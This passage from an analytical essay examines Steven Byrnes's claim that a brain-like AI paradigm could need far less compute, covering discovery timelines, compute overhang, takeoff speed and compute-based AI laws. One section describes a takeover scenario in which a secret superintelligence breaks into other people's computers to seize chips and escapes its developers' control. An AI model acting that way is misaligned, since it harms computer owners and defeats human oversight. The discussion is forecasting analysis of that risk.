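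Byrnes expects the early versions to go unnoticed. An LLM quickly gains a lot of ability by imitating human text, while a brain-like learner would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess. Until it was nearly finished, it would do little that LLMs don't already do better, so it would attract little money. He compares it to probabilistic programming today, which wins on a few benchmarks and has a few commercial users, though most AI researchers ignore it. This could explain why nobody has seen the new paradigm coming. It also makes the claim hard to test, because we would see no visible progress whether the discovery is two years away or 50.

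### Inventions that came late

Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely come many years after they first become possible. The exceptions he gives are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

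The suitcase and the bat show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but nobody was spending billions of dollars to find either. The chain reaction is a better comparison because so much depended on it. Physicists had to discover the neutron in 1932 and fission in 1938 before they could produce the first controlled chain reaction in 1942. Byrnes suggests that AI researchers may lack an equally necessary piece of knowledge. If so, the years before its discovery are weak evidence of how long the rest will take.

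Byrnes argues mainly from the human cortex, which he takes as proof that a very different learning algorithm exists, though nobody has discovered it yet. His critics doubt that it is so different. One cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning researchers have already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. The critic also points out that several newer network designs, including Mamba and xLSTM, match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most progress comes from scale. Another commenter answered that these designs may have the same limits because they share an overall approach. They all learn by gradient descent, so their results are good evidence against a much better design similar to the transformer, but weak evidence about other ways of learning.

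### The Riemann hypothesis falls

In 2025, Byrnes's main example of an unclaimed prize was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A proof would have earned a million dollars and lasting fame. Byrnes doubted that billions of dollars of corporate money would necessarily have produced one by then, or that the proof had to be complicated just because it was hard to find.

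On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. The next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

This supports Byrnes on one point, since an answer existed even though people had failed to find it for 167 years. A much more recent failure was no better a guide to whether a proof could be found. In August, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although it made progress on a related problem. Forecasters also got the timing wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove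 the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof around 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. He thinks many of them hadn't updated their numbers, but that even an up-to-date forecast would have been nowhere near 2026.

So far, the proof doesn't support Byrnes's other point, that a hard problem can have a short answer. Nobody has found a simple proof, though one may still emerge. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this version passed every check. Rubinstein's own guide for human readers is 265 pages long and relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.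 Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation but leaves out one essential estimate.

The proof also draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to a number theorist cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), so mathematicians in 1976 could not have written it. The Riemann hypothesis now looks more like the chain reaction, which had to wait for other discoveries, than like the wheeled suitcase.

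The case also gives Christiano's side some support. Once AI companies applied strong models to famous mathematical problems, this one was solved within months, which is an example of heavy investment leading to a discovery. It doesn't refute Byrnes, who had said only that heavy investment might not be enough.

### Two dates

General AI needs both enough compute and the right idea, so it arrives on the later of two dates:

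arrival = the later of (date when compute suffices, date when someone finds the idea)

Suppose the right method needs 10^30 FLOP, a thousand times the largest training run of 2026. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers will reach that level in early 2031. If someone discovers the method in 2040, general AI arrives in 2040 whether the method needs 10^30 FLOP or only 10^22. The lower requirement makes a difference only if the discovery comes before 2031. If it came in 2028, the lower requirement would bring general AI forward by about three years.

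If Byrnes is right about compute, there has been enough hardware since at least 2012. The gaming cards used to train AlexNet that year could each do about 1.6×10^12 FLOP/s, so a thousand of them at full speed would have reached his figure of 2×10^22 FLOP in about five months. A lack of compute would then not explain why the approach hasn't been found, but his estimate doesn't indicate when it will be.

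The best-known forecast of the first date is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra compared the compute needed to train a transformative AI with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The highest was all the computation done over evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. The lowest was the lifetime anchor, based on the roughly 10^24 FLOP that a brain does while growing up, and Cotra gave it a weight of only 5%. GPT-4 used 20 times that much in 2022 and still couldn't found and run a company, so the lifetime anchor's central figure was too low for LLMs, but this isn't evidence that it's too low for a learning method nobody has tried.

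The two dates also affect each other, because researchers find ideas by running experiments. In 2025 Greenblatt estimated that 3×10^23 FLOP, perhaps roughly what a human brain uses in a lifetime, cost about $200,000, and he expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about the same amount of compute. At the 2025 price, a laboratory can run 100 experiments of this size for $20 million, so it can afford many failures.

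Greenblatt thinks that cheap lifetime-scale experiments and growing AI investment are a reason to expect a new paradigm within 5 or 10 years, even if LLMs stall. But he thinks these two factors alone shouldn't raise the chance of general AI within ten years above about 25%. The progress of LLMs raises the chance further, partly because a new paradigm could build on them.

### How much does a failed search count?

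Years of searching without success should lower confidence that there is something to find. How much depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that a much cheaper approach exists. If it does, researchers have a fixed chance p of finding it each year. After n years without success, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = (1 − p)^n / ((1 − p)^n + 1)

The table compares a search that began in 2020, when GPT-3 reached lifetime scale, with one that began in 2012.

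| Chance of finding it each year, if it exists | Confidence after 6 failed years | Confidence after 14 failed years | Chance of discovery in the ten years after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 47% | 43% | 8% |
| 5% | 42% | 33% | 13% |
| 10% | 35% | 19% | 12% |
| 20% | 21% | 4% | 4% |

The starting year matters because a failed search is little evidence against a low-compute paradigm if researchers lacked the compute to test the right algorithm. This is a problem for Byrnes, because the less compute the paradigm needs, the earlier someone could have found it, and the more the failure to find it counts against its existence. Assuming a 10% chance each year of finding the paradigm if it exists, counting from 2012 instead of 2020 cuts confidence that it exists from 35% to 19%.

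The last column shows that after 14 failed years, no fixed yearly chance of discovery gives more than about a 14% probability of success in the following decade. This is because the long failure suggests that the approach doesn't exist if it would be easy to find, and ten more years probably won't be enough if it is hard to find.

Byrnes would reject the starting point of 50%, because he thinks the cortex proves that the algorithm exists. But even someone certain of this should take past failures to find it as evidence that it is hard to find and less likely to come soon. Suppose they initially think the yearly chance of discovery is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. After 14 years without a discovery, they should be 94% confident that it is 2%, and their estimate of the chance of discovery in the coming year should fall from 11% to 3%.

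The calculation's weakest assumption is that every year is equally productive. If search effort doubles every three years, the next three years will contain as much searching as all previous years combined, and the next ten about nine times as much. In the 5% row, the chance of a discovery in the next decade would then rise from 13% to nearly 33%, which is all the remaining confidence that such an approach exists.

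Some evidence suggests that little past effort went into finding a much cheaper approach. François Chollet has argued that OpenAI set progress back by 5 to 10 years, because leading laboratories stopped publishing their research and LLMs drew attention away from everything else. More recently, Flapping Airplanes, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have together raised over $3 billion to research alternatives to today's LLMs. But much of that money will go to new kinds of deep learning, and little to the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes has in mind.

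The searchers can also get better, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis. After 166 years without a proof, Laplace's rule of succession gave only a 0.6% chance of finding one in the next year, but the rule doesn't account for a new kind of mathematician joining the search.

### How long might the wait be?

In June 2025, Byrnes estimated that the next paradigm would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050. Judging by where researchers are now, he doubts it will take less than five years, and he says it could take more than 25. He won't rule out the early end because AI can change quickly. Deep learning was a backwater as late as 2012, and LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Those five years included time to build huge data centres and train a new generation of experts, which the next paradigm wouldn't need.

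Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that needing a new paradigm is no reason to expect a long wait. He asks how far back in AI's family tree researchers would have to go to find the point where LLMs took a wrong turn. LeCun would keep deep learning but leave LLMs behind, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. Alexander then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. If a years have passed since the last advance of a given size, then

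chance of waiting more than t further years = a / (a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance of an equally important advance within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is an even chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. He remarks that people who think LLMs will be enough for general AI expect it in about the same three to five years.

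The same formula gives the late dates. It can also be applied to an older landmark on Alexander's list, an early neural network called the multi-layer perceptron.

| An advance as large as | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Deep learning (2010) | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 2046 | 2085 | 2203 |

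Alexander's conclusion holds for LeCun and probably for Marcus. Byrnes wants to replace the learning principle itself, which is a deeper change than the one in 2010, and judging by the last row, his range of 2030 to 2050 looks optimistic. But the only information about AI used in a Lindy's Law estimate is one date, and choosing a different landmark moves the median by decades. The estimate is therefore too crude to rule out a late discovery, although it can show that an early one is plausible.

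Alexander regards the rule as an upper bound on the wait. New ideas may get harder to find as a field matures, but fields also attract more researchers, and he thinks the two effects usually cancel out. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems will increasingly do research alongside them. He also expects the next discovery to be put to use sooner. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up, and the data centres they built are now available for whatever comes next.

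He also argues that the leading laboratories have little reason to risk a change while LLMs still improve with scale. In the past, new paradigms became useful when extra compute stopped improving the old one. If progress stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories tried the proposals they already had, after which scaling would continue from where it left off. This assumes that one of those proposals works. They could include a JEPA variant or a neurosymbolic hybrid, but not Byrnes's algorithm, because nobody yet knows what it is.

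### Will LLMs get there first?

If LLMs reach general intelligence by themselves, a paradigm that needs far less compute could still follow, but it would no longer determine when general AI arrives. Byrnes is confident that LLMs won't get there by themselves. He thinks nearly all their power comes from imitating what people have written, so existing human knowledge limits what they can do. He also thinks no amount of reinforcement learning, images and video, or added software will change this. Nobody has reported an AI that met his standard of building a billion-dollar business without human help.

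By February 2026 he had refined this view. He no longer said that LLMs would "plateau", because he expected them to keep improving in many ways, as chess programs have. But he expected them to remain weaker than people in certain respects, and to struggle more with tasks further from their training data. He acknowledged that what they could already do would have surprised him.

The Riemann hypothesis was a severe test of this view, because the training data contained no proof to imitate. Alpöge contributed a lot. He writes, in the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, that he steered the work towards a promising combination of two ideas he had seen in a simpler setting, and that from then on Claude "far outpaced me". Other results needed less guidance. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. These results are hard to reconcile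 with a ceiling at existing human knowledge, at least in mathematics.

Byrnes can reply that mathematics is a special case. He thinks an LLM that learned from its own conclusions would eventually make mistakes, train on them and become more confidently wrong. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean catches the mistakes. But people invented mathematics without one, and company founders don't have one either. The 2026 evidence therefore counts against the broad form of his claim, but not against the narrower claim that LLMs can't build up reliable knowledge where nothing checks their work.

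### AI systems as the discoverers

An LLM might also find the successor to LLMs. Byrnes expects LLMs to help human researchers much as PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks, does, but not to do research on their own. He adds that an LLM making the discovery would matter little to his main concern, which is what happens afterward. But his range of 5 to 25 years reflects the pace of human researchers with better tools, so the later years become less likely if AI systems can run the search themselves.

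The strongest evidence for this from 2026 comes from work related to AI research. Much of AI research is programming, and in February a software engineer who interviewed Byrnes said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had finished a job in 30 minutes that would have taken him a whole weekend. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Yudkowsky (quoted by Mowshowitz) warned that the methods behind it should work for "anything you can definitely test", including attempts to make AI better at making AI.

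People can test a new learning algorithm by training a model with it and measuring what the model can do. If Byrnes is right about compute, a full-scale test would take about 2×10^22 FLOP and cost about $13,000 at Greenblatt's 2025 price. The compute in the largest training run of 2026 would be enough for 50,000 such tests. A company could let AI agents propose algorithms and try each one at full scale, which is impossible when each attempt needs 10^26 FLOP.

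But such a search needs signs of progress, which Alpöge and Claude had. The timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs from a result that OpenAI published on 6 October to the proof on 16 November. Byrnes himself says that a brain-like algorithm does nothing impressive until it is almost complete, so an agent testing 50,000 candidates might not be able to tell a near miss from a hopeless one. If Greenblatt is right that cruder versions would already be useful, the agents would have something to improve on and would probably find the complete method much sooner.

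## If the claim is true, how suddenly would AI capability rise?

If someone finds a method that reaches human-level AI with thousands of times less compute, the chips to run it will already exist, because companies have built huge data centres for LLMs. The world will have far more chips than the method needs, so the method's owners can scale it up at once. This surplus is called a compute overhang, and its size depends on how many chips there are and how much compute each copy of the AI takes to run.

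### How many copies could today's chips run?

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

An H100 equivalent is a measure of speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do. The specification in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* implies that an H100 can do about 2×10^15 of these per second, or 10^15 of the more precise 16-bit operations. At the 16-bit rate, the chips running at the end of 2025 could do

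16,000,000 × 10^15 = 1.6×10^22 FLOP/s

Dividing this by the compute one copy needs to think at human speed gives the number of copies. Byrnes's upper bound is 10^14 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10^15, and Cannell thinks a brain-sized circuit on GPUs would take 10^17.

The stock has grown a lot since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues through 2026, about 42 million H100 equivalents will be running by the end of the year. Figures in Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, imply a similar total of 44 million, but they include data centres still under construction.

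| Compute per copy (FLOP/s) | Copies at the end of 2025 | Copies at the end of 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 160 million | 420 million |
| 10^15 | 16 million | 42 million |
| 10^17 | 160,000 | 420,000 |

Copies can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a full-time employee. The chips of 2025 could therefore do the work of about 670 million people in the first row, but only 670,000 in the last, which is the workforce of one very large company. Byrnes expects enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, which holds only if his low estimate of the brain's compute is right. The numbers could be higher still if software can become far more efficient than the brain, as Forethought estimates.

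### Memory, price and ownership

These figures are upper limits, since chips rarely sustain their peak speed and some copies might not fit in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and is fast enough to run ten copies at 10^14 FLOP/s each. Identical copies could share one set of parameters, as an LLM's users do. But Byrnes expects the new AI to keep learning as it works, so its copies would gradually diverge. If each copy needed its own 100 gigabytes, Byrnes's current upper limit for a person's knowledge, 16 million H100s could hold only about 13 million copies instead of 160 million. Copies that stored only their differences from a shared original would need less memory.

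In practice, newer chips have improved faster than their FLOP/s. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run LLM agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li's index also accounts for memory and communication between chips, so the overhang for a method that needs a lot of memory may be growing faster than the FLOP/s figures show.

The chips are also in heavy use, so a new kind of AI would have to earn more per chip than the LLMs it displaced. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for LLM tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, and Epoch AI reports that the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026. Greenblatt's 2025 price for compute works out at about $2.40 per hour for an H100. At that price, running one copy of a human-level AI would cost 24 cents an hour if it needed 10^14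 FLOP/s, $2.40 at 10^15 and $240 at 10^17. Chip owners would have a strong reason to switch quickly at either of the two lower prices, but many human professionals would cost less than $240 an hour.

Nobody controls all of these chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though they rent much of it to others. OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. That is enough to run 17 million copies of an AI that needs 10^14 FLOP/s, or 17,000 copies of one that needs 10^17 FLOP/s.

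Finally, engineers would have to adapt the new algorithm to GPUs. Byrnes thinks they would spend a few months making it faster and more parallel rather than wait a year for a training run to finish. He also thinks they would do most of this before the method attracted any attention. If the algorithm depends on sparse, brain-like circuits, the work could take longer, and current chips might never run it efficiently.

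### From irrelevant to superintelligent in two years

An overhang makes a sudden jump possible, but the jump also depends on how quickly researchers can improve the first working version. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that they will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. At the low end, a single training run could produce the first impressive results and reach superintelligence in the same week. At the high end, fifteen researchers could do the work in two years, which is also roughly his upper limit for the time between the paradigm seeming irrelevant and superintelligence. He says the *AI 2027* scenario, in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, involves millions of person-years of research over the same range of ability.

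Byrnes's main analogy is again AlphaZero. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but after that, little more than extra training makes it far better than any human. He expects brain-like AI to follow the same course because it doesn't get its abilities by imitating people, so it isn't limited to their level. Once it is as capable as a person, developers can give it more neurons, run it faster, make copies and combine what the copies learn. If they get stuck, they can look for the brain's other tricks in some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which will be much easier to interpret once somebody understands the basic algorithm.

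This takeoff doesn't require AI to improve itself. Byrnes explains why with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = effort spent on improving AI / difficulty of improving it

People who expect LLMs to take off quickly usually think improvement will get harder, but that AI systems doing research will make total research effort grow faster than the difficulty. Byrnes thinks improvement will be easy once researchers have the right idea, so a small human team will be enough. Self-improvement might shorten the last part of the takeoff, but by then the AI would already be extremely capable.

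The new AI would still have to learn subjects its training hadn't covered. Byrnes imagines asking it about cryptocurrency as one such subject. It might have no answer at first, but after a day of reading and experimenting, equivalent to months or years of thinking at human speed, it would understand cryptocurrency better than any human expert.

He also expects superintelligence to arrive before the new AI is in general use, apart perhaps from some early versions in robotics. Until shortly before it became superintelligent, it would be less useful than an LLM, so it would have few customers. Its developers wouldn't need revenue to pay for huge data centres, and their engineers could make the next version much better instead of preparing the current one for release. Concerns about safety, or about the AI's own welfare, might delay release further. Even the developers might still be testing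 the system when it became superintelligent, so the public would have had no weaker version to learn from.

AlphaZero supports the claim that a system can move quickly past human level, but the rules of chess and Go gave DeepMind a perfect simulator and a clear result after every game, which developers of general AI would lack. An AI learning to run a company would have to wait for real customers or practise in a simulation that might be wrong. Byrnes could reply that people learn to run companies under the same conditions, but they take years, and faster chips would not make customers respond sooner.

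### Costlier versions first

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes presents Christiano's argument that takeoff would be gradual because developers can use more chips, higher speeds and many copies early on to make up for an algorithm that is still worse than a person's. Weak and expensive versions would therefore start to change the economy before better and cheaper ones arrive. In one such scenario, world output doubles over four years (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles in a single year.

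Byrnes replies that takeoff would be gradual only if some bottleneck kept the new AI below superintelligence for years while still letting it do impressive work. He can't see what that bottleneck would be.

Greenblatt suggests that compute efficiency would improve gradually. The cruder method he expects first might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top human experts, and researchers would take a while to bring that down to one lifetime's worth. More than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, he expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

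Training a system that needed a thousand human lifetimes of computing, or about 10^27 FLOP, would be feasible, because OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could do it in about a week at full speed. But if running the system were also 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, each copy would need 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1,000 H100s, and would cost about $2,400 an hour. All the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 could then support only 16,000 copies, so the discovery, though very important, would not immediately produce a large AI workforce.

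Greenblatt also doubts that a simple idea leads to quick results. He thinks the core of a modern LLM would fit in a 30-page guide, yet getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research. In a July 2026 update to his post, Byrnes replied that the long series of improvements to LLMs is somewhat overstated, and that the real improvements stem from LLMs' reliance on huge amounts of data and compute, so a brain-like algorithm would not have the same need for them. This distinction is reasonable, but it assumes that the first working version is already efficient, which is the point in dispute.

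Another commenter suggests that the brain might depend on 20 separate innovations, each hard to find. Researchers who found only some of them might build a general AI that is extremely expensive or only as capable as an unskilled worker. Byrnes thinks a system with essential parts missing would not do anything that LLMs can't, so it would still count as irrelevant. A third commenter supports Byrnes by comparing the brain to a steam engine. Inventors reached the modern engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Similarly, evolution reached the human brain through a series of working brains, but researchers who copy it might have nothing that works until they have every essential part.

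### Could imitation smooth the path?

Greenblatt thinks developers could combine the new method with LLMs and could also train it to imitate human work, using something like 10^26 FLOP on the best data. It would then be useful earlier, at a lower level of ability, and progress would look more continuous.

Byrnes thinks this would do harm. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A module that made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up would interfere with her learning. Greenblatt answers that the brain's algorithm doesn't need to use imitation in its present form, as long as developers can find some way to benefit from the data.

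The history of Go gives Greenblatt some support. The early versions of AlphaGo learned from human games before they improved through self-play, and DeepMind stopped using human games only with AlphaGo Zero. Byrnes compares LLMs to the Go programs that preceded AlphaGo, which were good but worse than the best people. Greenblatt points out that this analogy implies that LLMs will already have automated a substantial share of human work, probably with vast computing resources, before the new paradigm overtakes them. That is very different from a small team surprising a world much like today's. The mathematical results of 2026 make it more likely that LLMs will at least have transformed research by then.

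### How much compute separates an expert from a superintelligence?

Greenblatt uses AlphaGo Zero to estimate how quickly ability rises with compute. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best. With a little under three times as much compute, it gained about 1.9 standard deviations, measured against the spread in ability among Go players. Greenblatt thinks this probably overstates the speed, partly because the final version used a bigger network and trained for much longer. His final estimate is a gain of two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute.

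At that rate, going from a skilled player to one far better than any human, an improvement of 5.5 standard deviations, takes 30 to 300 times more compute. Greenblatt expects smaller gains, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, when AI systems reach the level of top human experts. The same improvement would then take about 40,000 times more compute.

Whether this causes a delay depends on how much compute the first human-level system needs. The table compares Byrnes's figure of 2×10^22 FLOP with the 10^27 FLOP implied by Greenblatt's factor of 1,000. It assumes that the largest training runs start at 10^27 FLOP and keep growing fivefold a year.

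| Returns to compute | Extra compute needed | Total if human level takes 2×10^22 FLOP | Total if human level takes 10^27 FLOP | Wait in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's fast estimate from Go | 30 times | 6×10^23 | 3×10^28 | 2.1 years |
| Greenblatt's slow estimate from Go | 300 times | 6×10^24 | 3×10^29 | 3.5 years |
| His expectation for AI at expert level | 40,000 times | 8×10^26 | 4×10^31 | 6.6 years |

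If Byrnes is right about compute, no row in the table involves a wait, because a 2026 training run could use even 8×10^26 FLOP. A company with OpenAI's chips could do that much computation in less than a week at full speed. The takeoff could then be very fast even if returns to compute are poor.

If the first version needs 10^27 FLOP, the takeoff lasts years, but possibly only a few. If the new method also becomes ten times more efficient each year, as Epoch AI guesses LLMs have, the waits shrink to about 0.9, 1.5 and 2.7 years, the first two of which are within Byrnes's two-year limit. Returns measured in a board game may not apply to science or business, but the calculation suggests that Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree more about what people will see before a takeoff than about how long it will last.

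Byrnes and Greenblatt agree that AI can go far beyond human ability, and Greenblatt accepts that a new paradigm could speed up progress substantially. They disagree about whether an unfinished version would be useful, whether it could build on LLMs and human data, and how inefficient the first human-level version would be. If unfinished versions are useful, companies will scale them up while they are still expensive, and the public will have some warning. If they aren't, nobody will have a reason to use 10^27 FLOP on one. Greenblatt thinks there is a less than 50% chance that a successor to LLMs would be brain-like, so he treats Byrnes's scenario as one possibility among several.

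The evidence favours Greenblatt on usefulness, since game programs, language models and image recognition were all worse than people but still worth using for long periods. But none of them was an attempt to copy a learning algorithm that already worked, so they are a weaker guide to what Byrnes has in mind.

### Who gains from a cheaper method?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more people afford to train a model with a given level of performance, while the performance effect gives everyone better performance from the compute they already have. Large investors can therefore reach new abilities first, even as older ones spread.

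Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch once they knew the method. At Greenblatt's price, the $180 million that Flapping Airplanes first raised would rent about 8,600 H100s for a year. That is enough to run 86,000 copies of a human-level AI if each needs 10^14 FLOP/s, but only 86 if each needs 10^17.

The performance effect favours whoever has the most chips. OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 was about 20 million times that of a single RTX 4090. A method that needs 50,000 times less compute leaves this ratio unchanged, because both sides can use it. At 1.2 standard deviations of ability for every tenfold increase in compute, the ratio would give OpenAI an advantage of almost nine standard deviations, if returns continued that far. OpenAI could also test many more variations of the method. Epoch AI's *Introducing the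 AI Chip Users explorer* calculates that a million H100 equivalents could handle dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. If each run needed a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the same chips could handle tens of thousands.

Small groups would catch up only if the method stopped improving with scale, or if the AI they could afford was already good enough for their purposes. The second condition is easier to meet, because people don't need the best AI in the world to automate an engineer's job or to cause harm.

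Timing could matter more than the number of chips. If the discoverers publish their method, companies with large clusters can copy it and soon overtake them. If they keep it secret, a small group might have the only superintelligence for months. Byrnes thinks such an AI could use even a short lead to gain power, for instance by breaking into other people's computers and using their chips to become more capable. In that case the AI itself might benefit most, and neither its developers nor the owners of the large clusters would remain in control.

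Christiano has suggested that earlier, safe AI systems could reduce this danger by using up the opportunities first. They could take profitable business openings, secure vulnerable computers and bid up the price of chips. Byrnes doubts this would be enough. He thinks that even after five years of widespread human-level AI, a much more capable system would find opportunities the earlier ones had missed. His argument works only if ability jumps sharply at some point, which again depends on how useful the unfinished versions are.

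### Do more chips now mean a bigger jump later?

For LLMs, using more chips now can make later progress smoother. If developers train the biggest models they can afford each year, they never build up a large stock of underused chips. But nobody can use a method that hasn't been discovered, so until someone finds it, every chip a company buys for LLMs adds to the number the new method could run on.

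Suppose someone finds the method at the end of 2029. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, almost 700 million H100 equivalents will be running by then, compared with about 145 million if sales stay at their projected 2026 level. Continued growth would make the overhang nearly five times larger, allowing that many times more copies to run. But at Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, it would add less than one standard deviation to the ability of a single system.

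The leading laboratories' compute may not keep growing fourfold each year. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026. Once these laboratories use most of the world's AI compute, that spending would have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing as fast. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

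More chips could also bring the discovery forward by letting researchers run more experiments. A method found in 2027 would have far fewer chips to run on than one found in 2029, so the jump could be smaller even though it came sooner. More compute also makes LLMs more capable in the meantime, which narrows the gap between them and the new system. The balance of these effects depends on whether the search is limited by compute or by ideas. By Byrnes's figures, researchers have had enough compute since 2012, so building more chips would do little to speed up the discovery and would mostly enlarge the jump that follows.

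The date of the discovery also matters because AI chips last only several years. If the discovery comes in 2040, most of the chips now running will be gone, though the factories, power supplies and data centre sites being built today will remain. The overhang will depend on how many chips companies are still buying in the late 2030s.

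## Which AI policies would stop working if compute needs fell sharply?

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI developers to cover. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and so far only a few rich companies could afford the largest runs. Some laws add a revenue test to spare small companies. If a new method needed far less compute, neither test would reliably identify the most capable systems.

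Suppose a developer with little revenue trains a highly capable system with 10^23 FLOP, the total implied by Byrnes's upper bound for the brain. At Greenblatt's 2025 price, renting the chips would cost about $67,000.

| Rule | Test | Would it cover this developer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP, as a guide | Probably, if the model is on the EU market |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Capability, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Yes if it matches the best models, but without the presumption |
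| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, large developers | More than $500 million in revenue | No |

### Europe can act on capability

The lower tier of the EU's rules covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model trained with that much compute or less can still count if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

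The developer would have to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer based outside the EU would also need a representative there. Releasing the model free under an open licence could remove all of these duties except the copyright policy and the summary.

The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk". Their developers must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Models with an open licence are not exempt. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in this tier. The imagined system used a hundredth of that, so the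 presumption wouldn't apply.

But a model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the tier however little compute it used. The Act's introductory text defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the Act's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition. The Commission can also decide to put a model in the tier, with or without an alert from its scientific panel.

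Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria for designation, which suit LLMs better than a brain-like system. A brain-like system would use little data and training compute, and a new developer wouldn't have the 10,000 business users that count as proof of wide reach under the Act. The Commission would have to rely on other criteria, such as test results, autonomy and the ability to learn new tasks.

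The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold, and the Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. The current complaint is that the threshold catches too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. Lowering it enough to catch the imagined system would catch many more, because an ordinary LLM with a billion parameters also takes about 10^23 FLOP to train, and no compute threshold can separate the two. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

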